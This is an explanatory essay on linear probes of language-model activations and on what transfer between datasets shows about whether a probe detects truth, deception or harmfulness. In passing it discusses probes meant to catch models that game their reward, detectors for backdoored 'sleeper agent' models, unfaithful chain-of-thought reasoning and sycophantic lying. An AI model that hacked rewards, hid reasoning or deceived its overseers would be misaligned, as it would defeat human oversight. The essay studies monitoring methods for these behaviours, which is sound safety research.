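# What transfer between datasets shows about whether a probe tracks truth, deception or harmfulness

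## What a probe is and what it means to track a property

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a label from a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Training the probe doesn't change the model. Researchers have built probes to tell true statements from false ones, honest replies from deceptive ones, and harmful requests from benign ones. A probe trained on one dataset often works on another without retraining, which is called transfer. Many people take transfer as proof that the probe detects something real, such as the model's own representation of truth. Whether that inference holds depends on what else the datasets have in common and on what it means for a probe to track a property.

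Researchers began using probes because neural networks are hard to interpret. Studies from 2015 and 2016 trained classifiers on word vectors and on the internal states of translation systems to find out how much grammar and meaning those systems had learned without being explicitly programmed with it (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). Safety researchers now want to use probes as monitors. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) proposes using them to catch, in real time, a model that games the scoring of its work. The usual alternative is to have a second model review the first one's actions and written reasoning, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker check.

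Probing requires access to a model's activations, so most of the published evidence comes from open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with up to about 70 billion parameters. This evidence may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Building a probe

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation vector, which is a few thousand numbers long in a model of seven to nine billion parameters. The experimenter has to choose a layer and a token position. Many choose the last token, because a token's vector in these models can depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's vector can depend on the whole text. Others average the vectors of all the tokens. The experimenter then runs a set of labelled texts through the model, stores one vector h for each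 text, and pairs it with the text's label, 1 or 0.

A linear probe turns an activation vector h into a score, s(h) = w·h + b. It multiplies each number in h by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. The weight vector w is the probe's direction in activation space, and the score rises as h moves along it.

There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression treats 1/(1 + e^(−s)) as the probability that the label is 1, and adjusts w and b to fit these probabilities to the training labels as closely as possible. It usually includes a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can easily overfit a few hundred examples. The other method sets w to the average vector of the positive examples minus the average vector of the negative examples.

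Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (3, 1) while false ones averaged (1, 1). The difference of means is (2, 0). A new statement with activation (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. The midpoint between the two averages, (2, 1), scores 4, so a probe with its threshold there classifies the new statement as true. The second number doesn't affect the score because the two groups had the same average on it. If the true statements had also been longer, and length affected the second number, the direction would have partly reflected length. Logistic regression can give little weight to a number that adds nothing once the others are known. The difference of means weights each number only by how far apart the group averages are, so the two methods can return different directions from the same data.

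A probe's training texts need not contain the behaviour it is meant to detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying model internals, describes a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. One pair of training prompts asked whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The detector's direction was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt. Neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in the training texts.

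These choices multiply the number of possible probes. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) takes vectors at seven depths of a model and fits ten linear variants at each, which gives seventy candidate probes for one property before any change of training data. Belinkov makes the same point by writing probing performance as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P), a function of the probe g, the model f, the data D_O used to train the model and the data D_P used to train the probe. So it is a bit misleading to speak of "the truth direction" of a model after fitting one probe. Researchers mostly use linear probes because a more flexible classifier might compute the property itself from other information in the activations. Barez and colleagues point out that high accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether the classifier did this or the activations already encode the property.

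### AUROC

Many of the studies report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine pairs of one true and one false statement. The 0.9 is higher than all three false statements' scores, while the 0.7 and the 0.4 are each higher than two. The true statement scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

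A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means perfect but reversed ranking. If the probe in the example had the opposite sign, its AUROC would be 2/9, or 0.22. On a large enough test set, a value that far below 0.5 means the scores carry information about the label but rank the examples the wrong way round. When this happens on a dataset other than the training set, it is an inversion, and it needs a different explanation from a probe that ranks at chance.

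AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 1 to all six scores leaves it at 0.78, but a probe with its threshold at 0.5 now classifies every statement as true, and its accuracy drops from four in six to three in six. A change of topic or text length can shift scores in this way, so the same probe may appear to transfer well in a study that reports AUROC and poorly in one that reports accuracy. A working monitor needs a threshold, so a high AUROC on new data is not enough to show that a probe can serve as one.

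### Where the labels come from

Datasets for truth probes usually consist of short declarative statements. Experimenters either fill a template such as "The city of X is in Y" from a table of facts, once with the right country and once with a wrong one, or pair quiz questions with right and wrong answers. They label each statement by whether it agrees with the facts.

Deception is harder to label because it depends on how a speaker uses a statement. Researchers can instruct the model to answer honestly in some prompts and lie in others, then use the instruction as the label. They can also put the model in a role where lying is advantageous, such as a trader hiding a bad deal, and have a person or another model grade the reply. A model that repeats a popular misconception says something false without deceiving anyone, while a model that carefully selects true statements can mislead. A deception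 label therefore assumes something about what the model itself takes to be true, which is difficult to establish.

Harmfulness labels mostly depend on which dataset a request comes from. *False Sense of Security* (2025), a study of probes for malicious input, labels requests from HarmBench and AdvBench as malicious and those from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, as benign. This takes little effort and is mostly correct, but the label then coincides with every other difference between the collections, including who wrote them and in what style.

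### Decodable, measured, used

When a probe does well on held-out examples, people draw at least three different conclusions from it, often in the same sentence.

In one sense, a probe tracks a property if the label is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations. Performance on held-out data is direct evidence of this. Belinkov notes that training a probe can count as estimating the mutual information between activations and label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Decodability is a modest claim in this sense, because the model computes its activations h from the input text x, so they cannot hold more information about a label z than the text did (I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x)). A successful linear probe also shows that a weighted sum of the activations can pick up that information.

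Another conclusion is that the score measures the target property. This requires the score to rise because a statement is true, not because of a confound, which is another feature that correlates with truth in the data. Klein gives the example of restaurant reviews, where people who liked the service also tend to have liked the food. A probe for opinions of the service may partly measure opinions of the food and can still have as high an AUROC as a probe that doesn't.

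The strongest conclusion one could draw from a probe's success is that the model uses the property, so that removing the information would change its output. Belinkov observes that early work largely assumed this, but training a probe doesn't test it. The experimenter trains the probe on a finished model's activations without examining what the later layers do with them. Those activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that, as Barez and colleagues put it, "downstream computation never accesses". Testing whether the model uses the property requires adding the probe's direction to the activations (steering) or removing it (erasure) and checking whether the output changes.

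How well a probe's score tracks truth is a separate question from whether the model uses the direction the probe reads. The score could track truth closely even if the model did not use that information when composing a reply. Conversely, the model might rely on a direction that mixes truth with another property, such as how familiar a phrase is. Steering along that direction would change the model's answers, but the score would still be a poor measure of truth.

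Which of these matters depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues argue that a safety filter only has to detect a dangerous state, which it can do without any account of the mechanism. That seems right, so developers of a monitor don't need to show that the model uses the property being probed. They still need to show that the probe measures that property, because the monitor will meet inputs that nobody has labelled, where the confounds of the training set may no longer accompany it. Decodability on the old data gives no assurance about those inputs. In the same survey, Barez and colleagues accept probing for early detection and triage but reject it as a basis for judging whether a model is safe.

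### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They can't measure a person's anxiety directly to check whether an anxiety test is right. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called the work of defending such a test construct validation. They held that it applies whenever a test is interpreted as a measure of an attribute that is not "operationally defined". Construct validity is the degree to which the evidence supports that interpretation of the score.

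Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he hears that he has failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support the claim that X predicts sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add more imagined findings. X correlates .45 with how tense the student's fraternity brothers think he is, .55 with how poorly he thinks after a painful electric shock, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. A probe's held-out performance on its own dataset is like the correlation with sweating. It shows how well the probe predicts the dataset's labels but leaves open which property the probe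 measures.

A probe can match its labels suspiciously well. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence-test item that correlated .95 with age among schoolchildren, since children of the same age differ in intelligence. A harmfulness probe that perfectly separates two collections of requests, including borderline ones, deserves similar distrust. Cronbach and Meehl also list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may be faulty. If a truth probe trained on geography fails on arithmetic, the probe may never have tracked truth, the model may represent the two kinds of truth differently, or the arithmetic labels may contain errors.

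Cronbach and Meehl hold that correct predictions support a theory more when they are numerous and concern outwardly different things. Each such prediction draws on a largely separate part of the theory, and a rival explanation would have to fit them all. A probe's transfer to a second dataset, with other topics and authors, looks like a correct prediction of this kind. If the probe's score still separates true statements from false ones there, the peculiarities of the first dataset are a less likely explanation for the separation.

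Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, used the term "convergent" for this kind of support, where independent ways of measuring the same trait agree. They emphasized independence because every test combines a trait with a method, and similar methods can make scores agree. Agreement shows reliability when the methods are very similar and validity when they are very different, with a continuum in between. For probes, much of the method is the format of the dataset. Transfer from one list of template sentences to another is therefore close to the reliability end, while transfer from such a list to long conversations in which a model lies for gain would be much closer to the validity end.

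Campbell and Fiske also required discriminant evidence, which shows that a score does not closely track things it is not supposed to measure. Their classic example of a failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its parts, which covered memory for names and faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated only .23 to .31 with one another. They correlated .31, .48 and .47 with the corresponding parts of a test of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait. The equivalent test for a probe is to hold the target property fixed, change something else, and see whether the score changes. Transfer can supply convergent evidence, whose strength depends on how different the datasets are, but it does not include this test.

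## What transfer can and cannot establish in principle

Researchers sometimes present transfer as evidence of construct validity. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tests truth probes on three collections of statements, about city locations, medical indications and word definitions. It lists the probes' good performance on collections they weren't trained on among the findings that "provide strong evidence for the overall validity" of the method. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is more cautious. Its probes, trained on plain statements, also rank true statements above false ones in a chat format, with AUROCs of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B, but the paper grants that they may track coherence, or the probability the model assigns to the text, instead of belief.

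### A confound that every dataset shares

Suppose a probe reads only one binary feature, such as whether a sentence has familiar phrasing, and scores 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Each of five datasets has 50 true statements and 50 false ones. In each dataset, 45 of the true statements and 5 of the false ones have the feature, so it agrees with truth in 90% of cases.

Pairing each true statement with each false one gives 2,500 pairs. The true statement scores higher in 45 × 45 = 2,025 of them, and the false one scores higher in 5 × 5 = 25. The other 450 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (2,025 + 225)/2,500 = 0.9 on all five datasets, although the probe does not measure truth itself.

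Now take a sixth dataset with the agreement reversed, so that 5 of the 50 true statements and 45 of the 50 false ones have the familiar phrasing. The probe scores the true statement higher in 25 of the 2,500 pairs, the ties add 225, and the AUROC is 0.1. In general, if the feature agrees with truth at rate a among both true and false statements, the AUROC is a² + a(1 − a) = a, so the probe's transfer score on such a dataset is just the feature's agreement rate there.

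A noisy probe for truth could also score 0.9 on the first five datasets, but it would still score 0.9 on the sixth. Adding more datasets with 90% agreement will not distinguish the two probes. Such confounds occur in practice. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) finds that many published probes track features that correlate with truth in the training data, such as compliance with instructions or the likelihood of a response.

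The same problem arises in image recognition. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a classifier that has learned to recognise cows by the green pasture behind them. If pastures appear in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the difference suggests that the background is not part of what makes something a cow. Shuffling the two collections together removes this evidence, and the evidence would not exist if the rate were 90% in both countries.

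So how the datasets differ matters more than how many there are. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, the number of examples needed from each dataset to recover the stable feature is inversely proportional to the number of datasets and to the square of a measure of how far they differ, so doubling that measure helps as much as quadrupling the number of datasets. Recovery also depends on the learning method. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves that the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, which is designed to find features whose relation to the label is stable, can miss them even with infinitely many training datasets.

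### A score that mixes truth with a confound

A probe that reads only a confound is an extreme case, and a conflict test set exposes it. Klein gives an example that is harder to catch. Let T be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and let N be 1 if the confound is present and 0 if it isn't. One probe's score is T. Another's is T + αN, where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6 the scores are:

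| Statement | Score T | Score T + 0.6N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, confound present | 1 | 1.6 |
| True, confound absent | 1 | 1.0 |
| False, confound present | 0 | 0.6 |
| False, confound absent | 0 | 0 |

The lowest score for a true statement is 1.0 and the highest for a false one is 0.6, so both probes have an AUROC of 1 on every dataset, including a conflict test set that contains only the two middle rows. But if a false statement is rewritten to add the confound and remains false, the mixed score rises from 0 to 0.6 while the pure score does not change.

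Klein calls performance on a conflict test set "a stress test, not a validity measure", and points out that a score of −N can also pass it. That score contains no information about T beyond the confound N, but it perfectly ranks a test set in which the relationship between T and N is fully reversed. It would fail on ordinary datasets, so a probe that does well on both kinds cannot be measuring N or −N alone, though it can still be measuring a combination, T + αN.

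A confound matters even when a score that mixes it with truth would rank perfectly without noise, because real scores are noisy. If the pure and mixed scores both carry normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pure score has an AUROC of 0.92 on any dataset. The mixed score has an AUROC of 0.97 where the confound agrees with truth in 90% of cases and 0.71 where the two always conflict. A researcher who compared the probes on five datasets where the confound usually agrees with truth, and kept the one with the best transfer, would choose the mixed one. In Klein's experiments on two models of seven to nine billion parameters, real probes with equivalent AUROCs could differ several-fold in their response to a confound.

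The extra term can arise because the target property and the confound are correlated in the training data, or because their directions in the activations overlap. Klein separates these causes in a simulation with artificial activations of 256 numbers, using one direction for the target and one for the confound. Sensitivity here is the shift in score when only the confound changes, as a fraction of the gap between the two target classes. With the directions at right angles, sensitivity rose from about 0 when target and confound were uncorrelated in the training data to about 0.75 when they agreed in 90% of examples. When Klein kept the training data uncorrelated and let the directions overlap, sensitivity rose by 0.83 to 0.87 over the range of overlaps, while the AUROC of the standard probes changed by at most 0.03. Balancing the training data therefore removes the contamination caused by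 correlation but may leave the contamination caused by overlapping directions.

### How much evidence each dataset adds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a probe tracks either truth or a confound that most datasets share. As an invented example, say it transfers well to a new dataset with probability 0.9 if it tracks truth and 0.8 if it tracks the confound. Good transfer to one dataset then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 in favor of truth. Five independent successes give 1.125⁵, or about 1.8, which raises the probability that the probe tracks truth from 50% to 64%.

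Suppose the experimenter instead builds one conflict test set, on which the truth-tracking probe does well with probability 0.8 and the confound-reading probe with probability 0.02. Success on it has a likelihood ratio of 40, which moves even odds to a 98% probability that the probe tracks truth. Matching that would take successes on 32 independent ordinary datasets. A failure on an ordinary dataset shifts the odds more than a success does. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which more than cancels the five successes.

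The figure of 40 applies only to the rival hypothesis that the probe tracks the confound whose relation to truth is reversed in the test set. A mixed score with a modest α might pass the same test with probability 0.7, and success would then favour the pure truth probe over it by a factor of only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. A confound that nobody thought of will usually keep its ordinary relation to truth in the conflict set, so the results there are little evidence of whether the probe tracks it.

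Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the results are independent, both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false (Stegenga and Menon 2017, *Robustness and Independent Evidence*). Results from similar datasets are unlikely to be independent if the hypothesis is false. If a probe detects familiar phrasing and works on template sentences about cities, it will almost certainly work on sentences about rivers from the same template, so the second success adds hardly any evidence that it tracks truth.

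Dependence between results can greatly weaken the evidence from repeated successes. If the five results are always all successes or all failures under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio for five successes is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, the same as for one. If this holds only for the confound-reading probe, and the truth-tracking probe's failures are independent, five successes have a probability of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, under truth and 0.8 under the confound. The ratio is then 0.74, so five successes count slightly against truth.

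Stegenga and Menon give an example with the same structure. A detective finds a murderer's blond hair and type A blood. Each trait is more common among the suspects from La Jolla (60%) than among the others (40%). But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together make it less likely that the murderer is from La Jolla.

Stegenga and Menon also describe a case of evidence that looked more varied than it was. Around 1960, cell biologists believed they had found a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. They had seen it with both electron and light microscopes, after fixing the cells in several ways. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact, and Stegenga and Menon trace the false agreement to a shared technique for preparing the samples. The corresponding step for probes is dataset construction, since five datasets on different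 topics may all use the same method of turning true sentences into false ones. A shared weakness doesn't make the conclusion false, however. The six kinds of evidence published in 1944 that genes consist of DNA all depended on one purification step, which critics distrusted, but the conclusion was right.

Full independence between tests may be too much to ask. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that scientists rarely have it, and that a further test adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests had not ruled out. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Other kinds of pollen moved too, which ruled out the peculiar shape of the first grains as the cause, but a vital force in pollen could still have explained the motion. Powdered minerals also moved. The mineral test differed from the pollen tests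 in only one respect, but that difference was enough to rule out a vital force. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account where the agreeing results come from theoretical models, but test datasets are closer to Brown's experiments.

Testing a truth probe on a sixth topic in the same template does little to show whether it tracks truth or something correlated with truth, such as familiar phrasing. A dataset in which the false statements have the more familiar phrasing is a better test, even if its topic is the same as before, because a probe that tracks familiarity would tend to label those false statements as true.

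### What successful transfer does rule out

Ordinary transfer eliminates some rival explanations. If a feature predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to it in the test data, a probe that reads only that feature will have a test AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.9 shows that the probe has learned something else, at least in part. It cannot have merely memorised its training examples, or relied entirely on the habits of one author or a quirk in how one team collected the data.

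Classifiers often rely on features specific to the datasets they were trained on. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), classifiers that used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts did 8.4 percentage points worse when the test data came from a dataset absent from training. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers generalise did not close the gap. One of them, which projects out the part of the activations that identifies the dataset, made performance slightly worse, apparently because that part also carries information about safety.

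Successful transfer doesn't rule out that the probe tracks some other feature the datasets share. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) distinguishes external validity, which is whether a result generalises across populations, from construct validity, which is whether it generalises across ways of operationalising the same concept, though it notes that the line can be blurry. A probe that tracks familiar phrasing can have excellent external validity, because it will work on every dataset in which familiar phrasing goes along with truth. A new dataset tests construct validity only to the extent that it also changes how truth shows up in the text.

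### What failed transfer may mean

A failure to transfer is easier to over-interpret than a success, because many different faults can cause it. The possibility most damaging to the probe is that it relied on a confound that is missing or reversed in the new data. If so, its AUROC should rise and fall across datasets with how well the confound agrees with the label.

The model may also represent one property in several ways. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of truthfulness probes from different tasks have nearly orthogonal directions, and that transfer succeeds only between probes whose directions align. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that such results don't show that the model lacks a general representation of truth, since directions that work across domains can exist even where transfer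 between pairs of datasets is poor.

Suppose that going from false to true shifts the average activation by (1, 3, 0) in one dataset and by (1, 0, 3) in another. The difference-of-means probes have a cosine similarity of 0.1. If each number carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, either probe has an AUROC of about 0.67 on the other's dataset, but the direction (1, 0, 0) has an AUROC of 0.92 on both. Training on either dataset doesn't produce this shared direction, because each dataset also contains a stronger signal that the other lacks.

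Sometimes the probe still ranks examples from the new dataset correctly, and only its threshold is wrong. A few labelled examples from that dataset are then enough to reset the constant b.

A probe can transfer poorly because its direction was badly estimated, even if the model represents the property. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes scored only 0.59 to 0.62 on sycophantic lying, in which a chat model drops its own answer to agree with the user. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that such probes overfit to variation peculiar to their own task. In its experiments on a Gemma model, transfer reached 0.83 when probes were restricted to a smaller subspace that the two tasks share. The two studies used different models, so this result doesn't establish why the probes in the earlier study scored low, but it shows that a low transfer score can depend on the fitting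 method.

Good results on the original task cannot rule out that a probe's direction was badly chosen. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play a game in which it should tell a secret to an ally and lie about it to a rival. Two probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The choice of layer, token or prompt can matter just as much. Some of Jayabahu's probes ranked the rival trials perfectly at earlier layers and in reverse at later ones. Chat formats differ, so the third token from the end may be part of a fixed header in one model and a word of the user's message in another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on arithmetic statements and tested them on factual ones. With bare statements, probes trained on one of the arithmetic sets transferred only weakly.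 When the prompt told the model to assess whether the statement was true, the average AUROC for the same set was 0.96.

A linear probe may also miss information that a nonlinear probe would find. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear probes did, so a linear probe's failure does not show that the information is absent.

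Finally, the two datasets may use the same label for different things. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. When researchers instructed models to reason unfaithfully, probes could detect the unfaithful reasoning in all seven models, and more easily than any other kind. But those probes did not transfer to either of two sets of examples that annotators had judged unfaithful. Examples in which a hint had swayed the model's answer were messier, yet probes trained on them did transfer in some settings. If "unfaithful on request" and "unfaithful" are different properties, a probe can detect the first accurately and still fail to detect the second.

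### Why inversion is informative

An AUROC of 0.1 carries as much information about the labels as 0.9 does, and more than 0.5 does, if it isn't due to chance. With 50 true and 50 false statements, the AUROC of a probe whose scores are unrelated to the labels varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so chance could explain a result of 0.4 but not 0.1.

Noise alone cannot explain an inversion, because it moves the AUROC of a weak truth probe towards 0.5 but not below it. An inversion requires a reversed confound, a representation of truth whose sign changes with the context, or a change in what the label means. The mixed score T + αN shows when a reversed confound is enough. On a fully reversed test set without noise, every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores α. The ranking inverts only if α is greater than 1, meaning that the confound has more weight in the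 score than truth does. If α is exactly 1, all the scores tie and the AUROC is 0.5, so a result at chance may come from a probe that reads both features strongly and equally.

The way statements are labeled can produce the same pattern. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on statements that followed a request to pretend to be dishonest, and it scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. They had labeled true statements in the training data as lies because those statements defied the user's request. A probe that tracked factual truth would therefore also have given inverted predictions on the ordinary statements.

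Jayabahu also warns against concluding that a model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it when its truth probe falls below chance. The probe still ranks the examples by something related to truth, but in reverse. Flipping the sign of its score doesn't fix the problem unless we know what that something is. For the probe that tracks familiar phrasing, the flip would change the result from 0.1 to 0.9 on the sixth dataset but from 0.9 to 0.1 on the other five.

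## Transfer studies of truth probes

Some of the earliest truth probes transferred well between topics. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell assembled 6,084 short statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained probes on five of these topics and tested them on the sixth. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. The best of ten probes for each test was between 69% and 97% accurate on the topic left out. Accuracy was highest on capitals, which overlapped with the cities data.

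Then they negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, depending on the layer, and accuracy on companies fell from 72–77% to 43–56%. Since about half of the negated statements were true, most of these probes did worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the negation would classify a statement and its negation the same way, so its accuracy would drop from 82% to about 18%. Most of the measured accuracies lie between that and chance, so the negation changed many of the classifications, but not as many as it should have.

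Levinstein and Herrmann also trained new probes on all seven topics plus 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth only in affirmative statements. That seems right for the original probes, but the retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because negated statements made up only about 3% of the new training data. That data also contained the affirmative version of every test statement, with the opposite label.

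### Training on statements and their opposites

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) examined whether better training data would solve the problem. They used the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and wrote datasets that each had one topic and one template, such as "The city of X is in Y", "The Spanish word X means Y" and "x is larger than y". They made other datasets by negating these statements or joining two of them with "and" or "or", and took three messier collections from earlier research. They also tried to remove easy cues. For example, they drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

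They trained probes on the city statements or the number comparisons, with or without their opposites, and tested them on all the other datasets. On the two larger models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the Spanish vocabulary statements with more than 95% accuracy. This transfer is impressive because the two kinds of statement differ in both topic and sentence pattern.

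Training probes on statements and their opposites improved average accuracy on the other datasets. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements, most of the gain was on negated Spanish statements, so the probes may have learned only to handle "not". But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, and neither dataset contains "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that opposites cancel a confound. Affirmative statements that link closely associated words, such as "Paris" and "France", tend to be true, while negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", tend to be false. A probe trained on both kinds can't rely on association to predict truth.

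A similar confound is how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it:

| Statements | Correlation of truth with text probability |
| --- | --- |
| Cities | 0.85 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 |
| Cities, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish words, negated | −0.89 |

They then trained probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely one. These probes did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on some of the datasets where truth and text probability are negatively correlated. A probe that classifies both affirmative and negated statements correctly must therefore be detecting something besides text probability. This discriminant evidence depends on the choice of datasets, since adding more affirmative statements would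 not have supplied it.

The same data do not rule out other explanations. Marks and Tegmark wrote only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### Why negation defeats some probes

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer a geometric explanation of the negation failure. They found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace of the activations in Gemma and LLaMA models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. One direction, t_G, corresponds to truth in general. The other, t_P, depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Affirmative statements lie further along t_P when they are true, and negated statements lie further along it when they are false.

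Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The account then amounts to

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is an average activation. Going from false to true shifts the activation by 2(t_G + t_P) in affirmative statements and by 2(t_G − t_P) in negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false statements is proportional to

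(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe transfers if t_G is longer than t_P, ranks at chance if they are equally long, and reverses the ranking if t_P is longer.

The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements, estimate t_G and t_P separately, and use t_G to judge truth. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, trained on simple statements, was 94% accurate on statements of that kind. On 52 scenarios in which a model itself lied after some preliminary context, it was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one of its authors acknowledged that t_G might itself be a combination of other features, because nobody can test every change of data. If so, it could fail on some new kind of text, just as t_G + t_P fails on negations.

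The relative length of the two vectors also changes between layers of a single model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative city statements were nearly perfect on held-out statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. From the middle layers on, the probes ranked negated statements well.

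This is roughly what the formula predicts. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity direction, whose share declined. The study therefore describes the two-dimensional subspace as a stage in the model's processing, not a universal feature of how models represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions separating true from false in affirmative and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, at right angles later, and finally aligned.

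Held-out accuracy at layer 7 alone did not reveal the inversion. However, a poor choice of layer can't fully explain what Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their probes were also small neural networks instead of linear classifiers, and the models differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

A model could plausibly develop a general truth direction because it would help the model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of what came next. The same separation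 would help a model trained on real text if reliable and unreliable statements cluster there too, but the experiment doesn't show how many kinds of statement a single direction would cover.

### Transfer between different tasks

Since 2025, the disagreement has mostly been about transfer between tasks that differ by more than negation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* used seven question-answering datasets and three models of up to 8 billion parameters, and labelled each example by whether the model's own answer was correct. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which are all collections of factual questions. Most other transfers substantially reduced performance. Probes for biology questions and for mathematical word problems mostly worked only within their own domains.

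The study also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets many weights to zero. This shows which of the 3,584 numbers in an activation each probe relies on. Probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of these numbers, but most pairs of probes shared less than 15%. The study takes the low overlap as a sign that the tasks have separate representations of truth.

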